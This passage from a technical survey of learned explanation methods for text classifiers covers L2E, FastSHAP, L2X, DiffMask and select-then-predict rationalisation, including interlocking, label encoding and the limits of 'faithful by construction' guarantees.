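| LRP | 1.87 | 2.09 | 2.89 | 2.43 |
| LIME | 11.06 | 11.31 | 6.96 | 5.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.33 | 3.24 | 4.51 | 1.80 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.16 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Masking random words gave 0.57. Each teacher has two scores because the two tests mask different sets of words. With the labelling version, five of the six students scored higher than their teachers, and the drop for KernelSHAP was not statistically significant. With the ranking version, five of the six scored lower. On film-review sentences, three labelling students and two ranking students beat their teachers. On the grammar sentences, which averaged eight words, neither the teachers nor the labelling students did significantly better than random masking. The paper's general conclusion that L2E is about as faithful as its teachers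 therefore fits the labelling version much better than the ranking version.

A student can do better than the method it imitates. The clearest case is KernelSHAP on film-review sentences. With 1,000 samples per text, it scored 0.22, worse than random words at 1.93, yet its student scored 2.81. Situ and colleagues suggest that 1,000 samples were too few for a single text, while the student could learn from the samples for all the training texts together. If noise pushes the score of "superb" up in some reviews and down in others, a student that cannot predict the noise does best by learning something close to the average. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied this effect directly in *Stochastic Amortization*, where they deliberately trained explainers on noisy scores that took little compute and found that training tolerated high noise levels.

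The student learns the teacher's systematic errors, because averaging cannot remove them. Random noise also does not explain the improvement on occlusion, which makes no random choices. One possible reason for the improvement is that occlusion undervalues a word whenever the text contains other evidence for the same decision. A student is also trained on texts in which that word is the only evidence, and may apply the higher score it learned there. An example in the paper fits this explanation. The classifier labelled two news items about Microsoft Windows as science and technology, with 99% and 98% confidence. The teacher marked "Windows" as important in one and "Microsoft" in the other, and removing its top words lowered the confidence to 14% and 66%. The student marked both words in both items, and removing the words it marked lowered the confidence to less than 1% each time.

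### Stability and agreement with human marks

The students were also more consistent from one text to another. For each test text, Situ and colleagues found the three most similar texts and measured the overlap between the marked words as intersection over union. On news items, the overlap was 8.2% for LIME, 12.4% for its ranking student and 6.2% for random words. Most of the other pairs showed the same pattern.

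Consistency is convenient for users but weak evidence of faithfulness. A fixed list of emotional words would produce very stable explanations of any sentiment classifier. If the classifier treats two similar reviews differently, their explanations should differ too.

To compare explanations with human annotations, Situ and colleagues used the film reviews annotated by Zaidan and colleagues. They tried to make the classifier depend on the passages people had marked by adding a copy of each training review with those passages masked, and training the classifier to label the copies "neutral". The marked passages could then stand in for the true explanation, but only roughly, because the classifier reached just 74.5% accuracy on test reviews.

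On positive reviews, token F1 rose from 14% for occlusion to 18% for its student, and from 12% to 17% for both gradients and DeepSHAP. It stayed at 17% for LIME and fell from 3% to 2% for KernelSHAP. The gains come largely from marking more words. Occlusion's student found 92% of the human-marked words, compared with the teacher's 42%, but precision rose only from 9% to 10%, so the student must have marked roughly twice as many words in total.

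Situ and colleagues also compared the stability of the same student's explanations with that of human rationales, after discarding every word that the annotators had not marked. The student's explanations of similar reviews overlapped by 5.86%, and the human rationales by 5.83%. This close match may be a result of the filter. If a student marks nearly all the human-marked words, removing the others leaves something close to the human rationale, so the two figures would agree however the student had chosen its words.

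### Empirical Explainers

Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, give the student a better start by copying the classifier's fine-tuned network. They replace the layer that outputs the classes with a new one that outputs one score per token, then train the copy to minimise the average squared difference between its scores and the teacher's. Unlike L2E's student, the copy does not receive the predicted label, but it begins with the features from which the classifier computes that label.

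They trained four such explainers for four language models. Integrated Gradients was the teacher for film reviews (about 25,000 training texts) and news topics (108,000). Shapley sampling was the teacher for deciding whether one sentence follows from another (about 100,000) and for detecting paraphrases (about 50,000).

Instead of training an explainer, one can run the teacher with fewer samples. Schwarzenberg and colleagues measured how many samples the teacher needed to get closer to the full explanation than the student did. The full explanation used 25 samples for news and 20 for the other tasks. Integrated Gradients needed more than 5 on film reviews and 18 on news. Shapley sampling needed more than 10 on the sentence pairs, and on paraphrases it was still further away than the student with 19. These comparisons use squared error, which Yang and colleagues found, using KernelSHAP, to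 be a poor guide to whether two word rankings agree.

The student approximates the teacher well in some explanations and poorly in others. In one positive review, it correctly gave little weight to "favorites" and "irritated", although both words usually carry sentiment, and a lot of weight to "It's overall pretty good". In another, it scored "tormented" as strong evidence against the positive label, although the teacher had not highlighted that word. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that what the student learned about a word in general can override the word's role in a particular text, but they call this speculative.

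They also stress that nothing guarantees the student's accuracy on new data, and they tested it only on texts similar to its training texts. They recommend it where users can tolerate errors, such as a search engine that shows which words of a query probably mattered. They regard the teacher's faithfulness as an upper limit on the student's, but the KernelSHAP result from L2E shows that when the teacher is noisy, a student can outperform the individual explanations it was trained on.

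### Amortised Shapley values

Yang and colleagues used a teacher with relatively little noise, Shapley sampling with 25 random orders, to score 25,000 Yelp reviews. For MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, they used 9,815 explanations that other researchers had already computed. They kept 80% of each set for training. Their explainer is a BERT model with one linear layer that turns each token's representation into a score, and the loss is again squared error.

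They then compared its word rankings with the teacher's on new texts:

| Method | Rank correlation with the teacher, Yelp | Rank correlation with the teacher, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Second run of the teacher | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The last row is a realistic ceiling because the teacher does not agree perfectly with itself. On Yelp, the trained explainer came closer to the teacher than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks, but on MNLI it was only a little better than KernelSHAP with 200. MNLI's smaller training set may be one reason. MNLI may also be harder to learn because a word's importance depends on the other sentence, whereas emotional words matter in most restaurant reviews. When Yang and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words and measured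 how much accuracy fell, the trained explainer did better than KernelSHAP with 200 masks on both tasks, but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000.

About 5,000 training reviews were enough to reach most of the agreement on Yelp. An explainer trained on Yelp also worked fairly well on film-review sentences, with a correlation of about 0.50, compared with 0.46 for KernelSHAP with 100 masks. Yang and colleagues still advise checking explanations of unfamiliar kinds of text before relying on them.

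Once trained, the explainer always gives the same scores for the same text, but those scores depend partly on chance during training. The scores from two explainers trained on the same Yelp data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.76. When the explainers were trained on different random samples of a tenth of the data, the correlation was 0.40. Users could easily overlook this variation because they see identical scores on every run.

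### L2X: choosing informative words

L2X comes from a different paper with the same main title. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, train a selector to pick k words that reveal as much as possible about the classifier's output. They express this as mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(selected words; output) = average of log P(output | selected words) + constant

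The constant does not depend on the selector, so only the first term matters. It is difficult to compute, because P(output | selected words) is an average of the classifier's output over all the texts that might contain those words. Chen and colleagues replace it with a second network g, which sees only the selected words and predicts the classifier's output. They train the selector and g together to maximise

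Σ p(y | full text) · log g(y | selected words), summed over the classes y and averaged over the training texts

For any choice of words, this gives a lower bound on the mutual information, up to the constant. The bound is exact when g predicts the correct distribution of the classifier's output given the selected words. In the example review, the classifier's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10. If g also predicts 0.90 and 0.10 from the selected words, the sum is −0.33, the highest possible value. If it predicts 0.50 and 0.50, the sum is −0.69.

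Gradients cannot pass through an all-or-nothing choice of words, so L2X uses the Gumbel-softmax trick during training. It adds random noise to the selector's scores and rescales them so that one word gets a weight near 1 and the others get weights near 0. It does this k times and keeps each word's largest weight. The same word can be picked more than once, so at most k words end up with a weight near 1. To explain a new text, L2X leaves out the noise and takes the k words with the highest scores.

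Given only ten words from each film review (the reviews averaged 231 words), the original classifier made the same decision as on the full text in over 90% of cases. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier in 84.4% of cases, slightly more than the 83.3% for people who read full reviews. The 84.4% excludes cases in which the ten words seemed neutral to them. Chen and colleagues did not report scores for other explainers on these reviews.

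*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that g is in effect a surrogate, a second model that L2X trains to match the classifier's predictions. This creates a weakness, because g and the selector can adapt to each other. In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues trained L2X to select a single pixel from images of handwritten digits, and g identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel cannot show which digit it is. The selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and encoded it in the pixel's position, a problem called label encoding. A selector for reviews could similarly pick "the" for every positive decision and "and" for every negative one, and a reader would learn nothing about the decision from those words.

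Jethani and colleagues proved that the training objective can favour such codes, and that the resulting explanations can leave out features that determine which other features matter. Suppose a blood test determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better basis for a prognosis. The selector can use the blood test to choose between the scan and the X-ray, then select only that one. Because g can infer the blood test result from this choice, the explanation can leave the test out. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor to predict from any subset of the input, which prevents it from learning a private code. They tested it on synthetic data, digits and chest X-rays, but not on text.

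The film-review results are some evidence that L2X was not merely encoding labels in its choice of words, because the score of over 90% came from the original classifier, which was never trained with the selector and so could not have learned to read such a code.

### FastSHAP: Shapley values without examples of them

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train an explainer to output Shapley values without computing any for it to imitate. KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for each text. FastSHAP uses the same regression error as the training loss for one network that serves all texts:

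loss = [v(s) − v(0) − Σ s_i · φ_i]², averaged over texts, classes and random masks s

Here v(s) is the probability when only the words in mask s remain, v(0) is the probability with no words, s_i is 1 if word i is kept and 0 if it is removed, and φ_i is the explainer's score for word i. The masks come from the same distribution as in KernelSHAP.

The earlier example with "superb" and "laughed" shows why this works. Keeping either word alone raises the probability by 0.50, and the two scores have to add up to 0.60. Scores of 0.30 and 0.30 give an average loss of 0.04 over the two masks that keep one word, and scores of 0.20 and 0.40 give 0.05. The loss is lowest at the Shapley values, 0.30 each, although training never uses those values as targets. Jethani and colleagues proved that this holds in general, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible network.

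FastSHAP adjusts the explainer's scores so that they add up to the right total. If the total should be 0.60 and the explainer outputs 0.25 and 0.15, the scores fall 0.20 short, so FastSHAP adds 0.10 to each. This adjustment never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values.

By default, v is a surrogate trained to predict the classifier's output from masked inputs, rather than the classifier itself. Using a surrogate avoids erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs, but it changes what the scores mean. They reflect the information that a feature carries about the classifier's output, so a word can receive credit because it tends to occur with the words the classifier uses.

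On four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, sampling methods needed roughly 200 to 2,000 runs of the model per example to match the accuracy of a single pass through FastSHAP. The FastSHAP paper also covers images, but not text. When Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to text, its rankings correlated only weakly with their reference scores, at 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. Two language models had to fit in memory at once, which left room for one text at a time with 32 masks, and training was unstable. Yang and colleagues blame the small number of masks, but the original experiments on tables also used only 32 to 64 per example, so the longer inputs or the tiny batches may have mattered more.

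### Hindsight bias

L2X, like the searches for sufficient words, looks for a small part of the text that is enough to recover the decision. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that this can misrepresent how the classifier reached the decision. A word may turn out to be unnecessary only after the classifier has processed the whole text. They use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that the classifier ignored such a word.

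They illustrate it with a counting task. A small network receives a sequence of up to ten digits and predicts whether one given digit occurs more often than another, such as whether there are more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8, 1, the answer is yes, because there are three 8s and two 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input keeps a single 8, because one 8 and no 1s also gives yes. But the network is correct more than 99% of the time, which it could not be without counting all the 8s and 1s.

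The single 8 would be enough as input, but it is not the set of digits the network used.

### DiffMask

De Cao and colleagues designed DiffMask to answer the second question. It looks inside the classifier while the decision is still forming. A network such as BERT processes a text in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. DiffMask attaches a small network, a probe, to each layer. The probe reads a token's original representation and its hidden state at that layer, and votes to keep or drop the token. To explain the text as of layer ℓ, DiffMask multiplies the votes up to that layer:

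z_i = v_i(0) · v_i(1) · … · v_i(ℓ)

A single vote of zero therefore removes token i. DiffMask blends in a filler as MaRC does, but learns the filler during training. It then reruns the classifier on the masked text and compares the new output with the original.

The probes learn to keep as few tokens as possible while the output stays similar:

minimise the number of tokens with z_i ≠ 0, subject to D(original output ‖ new output) ≤ m

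D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For sentiment, the limit m was 0.5. If masking lowers the probability of the positive class from 0.90 to 0.85, D is 0.01. If the probability falls to 0.50, D is 0.37, still within the limit, and if it falls to 0.30, D is 0.79, which exceeds the limit. The constraint therefore allows a considerable loss of confidence. To enforce it, DiffMask adds a penalty, c · (D − m), to the number of kept tokens. Training raises the weight c while D is above m and lowers it while D is below m.

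Votes of exactly 0 or 1 would give the optimiser no gradient to follow, so each vote is a random number from a Hard Concrete distribution:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / 0.2)

vote = max(0, 1.2 · s − 0.2)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and γ is the probe's output. The vote is exactly zero when s is below 1/6 and otherwise changes smoothly with γ, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow. A vote is non-zero about 58% of the time when γ is 0, and about 99.5% of the time when γ is 5, which is close to its value at the start of training. Exact zeros matter because even a very small multiple of a word's representation could leak information to the classifier. After training, a token's score is the probability that its mask value is not zero.

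On the counting task, a probe given only the digits keeps all of them equally, because its input doesn't yet indicate which ones matter. After the first layer has combined each digit with the question, the probe keeps only the 8s and 1s.

A variant of DiffMask masks hidden states instead of input tokens. The correct explanation is known for these hidden states, because the first layer of the counting network separates the digits in the question from all the others and the next layer counts them. Credit should therefore be spread evenly over the hidden states of the 8s and 1s. De Cao and colleagues measured each method's distance from this answer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and at most 0.69. DiffMask scored 0.00, compared with 0.18 and 0.24 for two methods that add noise to the hidden states, and 0.27 for both exact erasure and Integrated Gradients.

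No such answer exists for BERT. On film-review sentences, DiffMask masked 46.3% of the tokens while the classifier's F1 score barely changed, from 37.9% to 38.3%. DiffMask kept strongly positive and negative words through more layers than neutral ones. In a question-answering example, the question was where a football team had practised, and the passage also named the hotel where the team had stayed. Erasure kept little more than the answer, but DiffMask kept the hotel's name until layers 13 to 16 of 24, which suggests that the network was still treating it as a possible answer.

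### Does training on many texts remove hindsight bias?

DiffMask differs from searching for each explanation separately in two ways. It learns one set of probes for all texts, and each probe can read only the layers up to a certain depth. De Cao and colleagues present both differences as protection against hindsight bias, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

The closest they come is a version that optimises the mask for one text at a time. On a question-answering example, its explanation resembled that of erasure. On a film-review sentence, it masked every hidden state in every layer, because the learned filler could now adapt to that one sentence and supply the answer by itself. Optimising each mask separately therefore changed what the filler could do as well as how the mask was trained. When they also stopped learning the filler, no meaningful pattern emerged.

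The counting task shows what each restriction contributes. The first layer combines each digit only with the question, so every 8 in a sequence has the same hidden state. A probe that reads only that state cannot pick out one 8 from the others, however many sequences it trains on. The probe keeps the 1s as well because it trains on many sequences. Dropping all the 1s would be harmless for a sequence with more 8s, but would give wrong answers wherever the 1s are in the majority.

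A trained explainer that could read the whole sequence, or the network's last layer, could work out that the 8s are in the majority and keep just one of them. It could do this for every new sequence in a single pass, with the same hindsight bias as the search. De Cao and colleagues accept this point when discussing the Readout Bottleneck, an earlier method by Schulz and colleagues that also trains a network to predict masks. They consider its explanations prone to hindsight bias because the network reads later layers. They did not test this, because their experiments used the version of Schulz's method that optimises a separate explanation for each text.

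The same reasoning applies to L2X, whose selector reads the entire text before it chooses. An L2E student also reads the entire text, and if its teacher keeps only the single 8, the student learns to do the same.

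## Training a word selector and a classifier together

L2X trains its selector alongside a second network, which receives only the selected words and predicts the output of a fixed classifier. If the second network is trained to predict the true labels instead, it can serve as the classifier, and the two networks together form a select-then-predict model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for text two years before L2X.

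### Selector, mask and classifier

The model handles a text in three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of staying in.
2. The program draws a mask from these probabilities, with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it removes.
3. The classifier predicts the label from the kept words.

Lei and colleagues train both networks on labelled texts, without any human rationales, to minimise

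loss = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ · (number of words kept) + λ₂ · (number of switches between kept and removed words)

The squared error suits their data, whose labels are ratings scaled to between 0 and 1. The second term keeps the rationale short, and the third favours whole phrases. In the example review, "acting is superb" plus "laughed" has four words and four switches, one at each end of each piece. The phrase "acting is superb and" also has four words but only two switches, while four scattered words from the middle of the review would have eight.

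Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews, whose writers rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For 994 of the reviews, annotators had labelled which aspect each sentence describes. The selector for appearance kept 14% of the words, and 96.3% of these were in sentences about appearance. When they took the 13% of words with the highest attention weights, the figure was 80.6%. For palate, the hardest of the three aspects, the figures were 80.2% for the selector and 65.3% for attention. This is a lenient test, because any word in the right sentence counts as correct, even "the" or a full stop.

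### Gradients through an all-or-nothing choice

Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss changes when the selector changes slightly. If the probability of keeping "superb" rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the program will usually draw the same mask as before and the loss will stay the same. Occasionally the mask will change and the loss will jump, so the loss from a single mask provides no usable slope. The average loss over all possible masks does change smoothly, but computing it directly means evaluating every mask, and a text of twenty words has 1,048,576 of them.

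Lei and colleagues estimate the slope of that average from a few sampled masks, a technique known as REINFORCE. It uses the identity

gradient of the average loss = average of [loss for the mask · gradient of log P(mask)]

Suppose the selector keeps the word "superb" with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.2 with the word and 0.9 without it. The true slope of the average loss with respect to that probability is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so keeping the word more often would lower the loss. A sample that includes the word gives an estimate of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and a sample without it gives −0.9 / 0.5 = −1.8. These estimates average to −0.7, but neither is close to it and the first has the wrong sign. In a real text, the random choices for all the other words add more noise. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that this variance makes training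 particularly sensitive to the choice of settings.

The straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2013, computes the prediction with the all-or-nothing mask but computes the gradient as if each mask value were the probability itself. Every sample then shows how the classifier responds to each word's input, which usually gives a less noisy signal than one loss for the whole mask. But the gradient is biased, because the estimator uses the slope of the loss at exactly 0 or 1 as if it were the slope all the way between them. For example, the loss could be almost flat when the mask value for "superb" is near 1 and still fall by 0.7 as that value goes from 0 to 1.

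Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace the coin flips with a distribution called HardKuma. Its values are often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also lie in between, like the votes in DiffMask. For each word the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, and the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1. It then computes

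k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2 · k

mask value = min(1, max(0, t))

With a = b = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.575 and u = 0.9 gives 1. The value is exactly 0 in about 16% of draws and exactly 1 in about 21%. The randomness comes only from u, which does not depend on the selector, so an ordinary gradient can pass through the mask value to a and b whenever that value is strictly between 0 and 1.

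HardKuma also makes the rationale's length easier to control. The expected number of kept words is the sum of 1 − P(mask value = 0) over all words, which has an exact formula. The user can therefore set a target, such as 13% of the text, and training adjusts the penalty until the model meets it. With Lei and colleagues' loss, the user has to find a suitable λ₁ by trial and error.

At the same rationale lengths, HardKuma's precision on the beer reviews was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for Bastings and colleagues' own version of the REINFORCE model. However, HardKuma can give a word a fractional value even after training, so the classifier receives a weakened copy of a word that the rationale lists as kept. Jain and colleagues add that methods of this kind tend to set the representations of removed words to zero, which may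 disturb the training of transformers such as BERT.

### FRESH: training the parts one after another

Jain and colleagues avoid the gradient problem by not training the selector and the classifier together. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words of each text with any explainer, such as attention weights, gradients or LIME.
2. Turn the scores into an extract by keeping either the top k words or the span of k words with the highest total score.
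3. Train a new classifier on the extracts alone.

Suppose the explainer scores "superb" 0.30, "laughed" 0.20, "acting" 0.04 and every other word about zero. The four-word span with the highest total is "superb and I laughed", at 0.50. The second stage can pick the highest-scoring span in every new text, or a BERT model can learn from the resulting extracts which words to keep. The BERT model can also learn from human rationales where they exist.

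The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because FRESH discards that classifier's predictions. The extract explains the new classifier, which receives only the extract as input. FRESH therefore cannot explain a classifier that is already in use. It also has no feedback from the last stage to the earlier ones, so if the attention weights select unhelpful words, training the new classifier cannot change the selection.

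### Interlocking

Even with perfect gradients, joint training can settle on a poor rationale. Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this interlocking. They describe a text with two sentences, of which the first is more informative, and a selector that must choose one. The classifier learns only from the sentences it receives, so it becomes good at one kind and stays bad at the other. They illustrate this with the following losses:

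| | Classifier fitted to sentence 1 | Classifier fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

If the selector happens to start by choosing sentence 2, the classifier adapts to it and the loss settles at 2. The best combination has a loss of 1, but reaching it requires both networks to change at once. If only the selector changes, the loss rises to 10, and if only the classifier changes, it rises to 20.

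Gradual changes do not help either. Let π be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1. The average loss is 20 − 19π with the first classifier and 2 + 8π with the second. Even with the better classifier at each π, the loss rises from 2 at π = 0 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. Yu and colleagues proved that the loss in the general problem is also concave, meaning that it bulges upwards. This is because the average loss for any fixed classifier is linear in the selection probabilities, and the minimum of many linear functions is always concave. Gradient descent on such a function can get stuck at a poor end point.

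Yu and colleagues' fix, A2R, adds a second classifier that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. Sentence 1 usually gets at least a little weight, so this classifier can learn that it is useful. Training adjusts the selector to improve both classifiers' predictions and keep them close together. Under certain assumptions, the second classifier's loss doesn't have to rise before it can fall further. They discard this classifier after training because a sentence with a low weight can still influence its predictions. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) objects that A2R cannot guarantee an escape from interlocking and that the second classifier's influence has to be tuned.

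According to Brinner and Zarrieß, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose another repair, which is to train several selectors. A classifier that learns from several different selections is less likely to adapt to a single poor one. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) argue that all such repairs only reduce interlocking. They train the two networks separately and use a genetic search, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best of many candidate solutions and can therefore move past poor solutions where gradient descent gets stuck. FRESH also avoids interlocking, because its extractor never learns from the final classifier.

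### Label encoding: a classifier that is always right for no visible reason

Select-then-predict models are also prone to label encoding, the problem already seen with L2X. Suppose a selector has learned to classify reviews perfectly, and keeps only a single "the" from every positive review and a single "a" from every negative one. A classifier trained on these extracts soon learns the code and classifies every review correctly.

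The loss used by Lei and colleagues is lower under this arrangement. The code uses one word and at most two switches, and leaves no prediction error. The rationale "acting is superb" plus "laughed" uses four words and four switches, and the classifier's prediction may still be uncertain. The length penalty is meant to make rationales readable, but here it is smallest for the least readable one. Measuring sufficiency does not reveal the code either, because the model's prediction for the full text is already the one it makes from the rationale.

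Jethani and colleagues also proved that when the loss penalises length, the best solution encodes the label by selecting at most one feature, provided that the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. Encoding is still possible when the label remains uncertain, because each mask can stand for a different probability, and a text of twenty words has over a million possible masks.

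Training may never find such a solution. The clearest demonstration that it can is on images, where L2X identified handwritten digits from one pixel. For text, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* a positive beer review from which the trained selector kept only a full stop, though they say they picked the example by hand.

### Making the code useless

REAL-X prevents such codes by training the classifier on random masks, which keep each word with probability 0.5. Under these masks, "the" appears in both positive and negative reviews, so selecting it does not help the classifier predict the label.

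Jethani and colleagues also use the same kind of classifier, which they call EVAL-X, to test the selections. With EVAL-X, accuracy from the single pixels L2X selected fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, roughly the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. Accuracy from REAL-X's selections fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists also ranked four methods by whether the selected regions of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, and the next best was 2.29.

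Random masks rarely produce short rationales. Only about one in 52,000 masks of a twenty-word review keeps exactly one word, and for a review of several hundred words such a mask practically never occurs. The classifier in REAL-X is therefore trained on almost no extracts as short as those it will later have to classify. Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that training such a classifier to the optimum may be difficult in practice, though in their checks it performed similarly to separate models trained for each set of features.

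*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) offers an earlier remedy. It trains a complement classifier to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and trains the selector to make that classifier fail. A selector that keeps only "the" does badly because the complement classifier receives all the other words, including "acting is superb". The selector therefore has to move all the evidence into the rationale. The remedy is only partial, because the selector could still add a code word to that evidence.

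In the same paper, the selector first predicts the label and then uses that prediction to choose words. This should help it find relevant words, but it also moves more of the decision into the selector, where the reader cannot follow it. Brinner and Zarrieß say that a complement classifier also prevents interlocking, but Yu and colleagues themselves wrote in 2021 that earlier methods, including this one, do not solve that problem.

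Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, select a separate rationale for each class. For the positive class, one selector works on positive reviews and another on negative reviews. Both are trained to make a third network, the discriminator, classify their words as coming from a truly positive review. If the first selector chose "the", the second could easily do the same, since negative reviews also contain "the". The first selector can keep an advantage only by choosing words that are rare in negative reviews, such as "superb". The system also finds evidence for the class a review doesn't belong to, such as "plot is thin" in the example review. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, it is trained with the straight-through estimator.

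In FR, a method from 2022, the selector and the classifier share an encoder, the part of a network that turns words into features. Brinner and Zarrieß explain that both then rely on similar features, which makes a private code between them less likely. Liu and colleagues (2025) consider FR the most successful of several fixes that give the model extra access to the full text, but note that such fixes can still fail.

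### Defining and detecting encoding

The case of "the" and "a" is easy to recognise, but a selector can also encode its decision in sensible words. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. An explanation encodes if, for some selections,

P(label | these words occur in these places and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | these words occur in these places)

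If half of all reviews are positive and nearly all contain "the", the word's presence leaves the probability of a positive label at about 0.5. But if the selector chooses "the" only for positive reviews, its choice of that word raises the probability to 1.

Their main example has three coin flips, a, b and c, each with the value 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. An explainer that may show only one flip shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who sees that a is 1 and knows that the explainer chose it can infer that c is 1, even though the explanation leaves c out, and so can be 90% sure that the label is 1. Someone who knows only that a is 1 can be 70% sure, because half the time the label depends on b instead.

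Common evaluations fail to detect this. ROAR deletes the selected features, retrains a classifier on what remains and checks whether it can still predict the label. In the example it cannot, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove the same for an evaluation based on FRESH. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that when a test retrains a classifier on the altered inputs, the new classifier can also learn a code from the positions of the gaps.

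EVAL-X does better, because an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, as Puli and colleagues proved. But a short rationale often cannot reach that score, and among explanations that fall short of it, one that encodes can score higher than one that doesn't. In the coin-flip example, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation higher than one that always shows c.

Hsia and colleagues exploited EVAL-X on real film reviews. They took a classifier's decision and, using nothing else from the classifier, output the ten words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X recovered the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with the classifier's accuracy of 92.5%. This was within the ten-point margin they allowed before counting an explanation as encoded. With one word per review, EVAL-X recovered the correct label 61.5% of the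 time, so the test did detect the shortest codes. A good EVAL-X score therefore shows that the words carry information about the label, but doesn't show that the classifier relied on them.

Puli and colleagues developed another score, STRIPE-X, and proved that it ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does. This strict ranking is not always helpful. An explainer that always shows the first word of a review cannot encode anything, because its choice never varies, so STRIPE-X must rank it above a selector that finds strong evidence but whose choice of words conveys a little extra information.

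In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by training a student model to imitate a classifier and giving it explanations during training but not during the test. The student already has the classifier's label for every training text, so an explanation that only encodes the label is useless to it. An explanation helps only if it teaches the student something it can apply to new texts.

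### Correlations that the selector creates

Liu and colleagues argue that a code can grow from a chance imbalance, even if the selector has not already worked out the label. Suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative beer reviews, but an untrained selector happens to keep them slightly more often in positive ones. The classifier learns to use this pattern in the extracts. That rewards the selector for keeping full stops in positive reviews, which strengthens the pattern. The original data contain no such correlation, so cleaning the dataset would not help.

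To test how easily a classifier picks up such patterns, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review but gave it no incentive to choose informative words. A classifier trained on these extracts reached about 95% accuracy, close to that of a classifier trained on full reviews. The classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same extracts. They conclude that the extracts contained little sentiment and that the first classifier had learned meaningless patterns.

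The experiment only partly supports this. The 95% accuracy was on the training reviews, and the classifier did much worse on new ones, so it may have memorised its extracts. Unfamiliar input may also have lowered the full-text classifier's accuracy. The result does show that high training accuracy is weak evidence that the selected words are meaningful.

The proposed remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector trained to pick words that make the classifier answer wrongly. If the classifier has come to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and make the classifier answer "positive". Training then teaches the classifier to answer 50% positive and 50% negative for whatever the attacker picked, so it gradually stops treating the full stop as a positive sign. This could cause problems for reviews with mixed evidence. In the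 example review, the attacker might pick "plot is thin", and the classifier would learn to treat a real criticism as noise.

### What "faithful by construction" guarantees

Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction because its classifier receives only the extract. If an actor's name is not in the extract, the classifier cannot have used it. No post hoc method can guarantee this, because the classifier it explains receives the whole text.

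The guarantee depends on removing the unselected words before the classifier processes the text. After BERT's first layer, each word's representation may contain information from every other word, so hiding words later would not be enough. If the model replaces the removed words with blanks, the classifier still has access to the length of the text and the positions of the kept words. A selector could then signal the class by keeping the first word for one class and the second word for the other. Deleting the words and closing the gaps prevents this, but the selector could still signal the class through its choice of words.

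Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the classifier. The selector uses the entire text, and the rationale does not show why it selected those words. For example, the selector in a model that screens job applications could pick out an applicant's weaknesses when the text contains "she" and strengths when it contains "he". The classifier would never receive either pronoun, and every rationale would consist of relevant remarks about the applicant's work, so none of the rationales would reveal that the model as a whole discriminates by sex.

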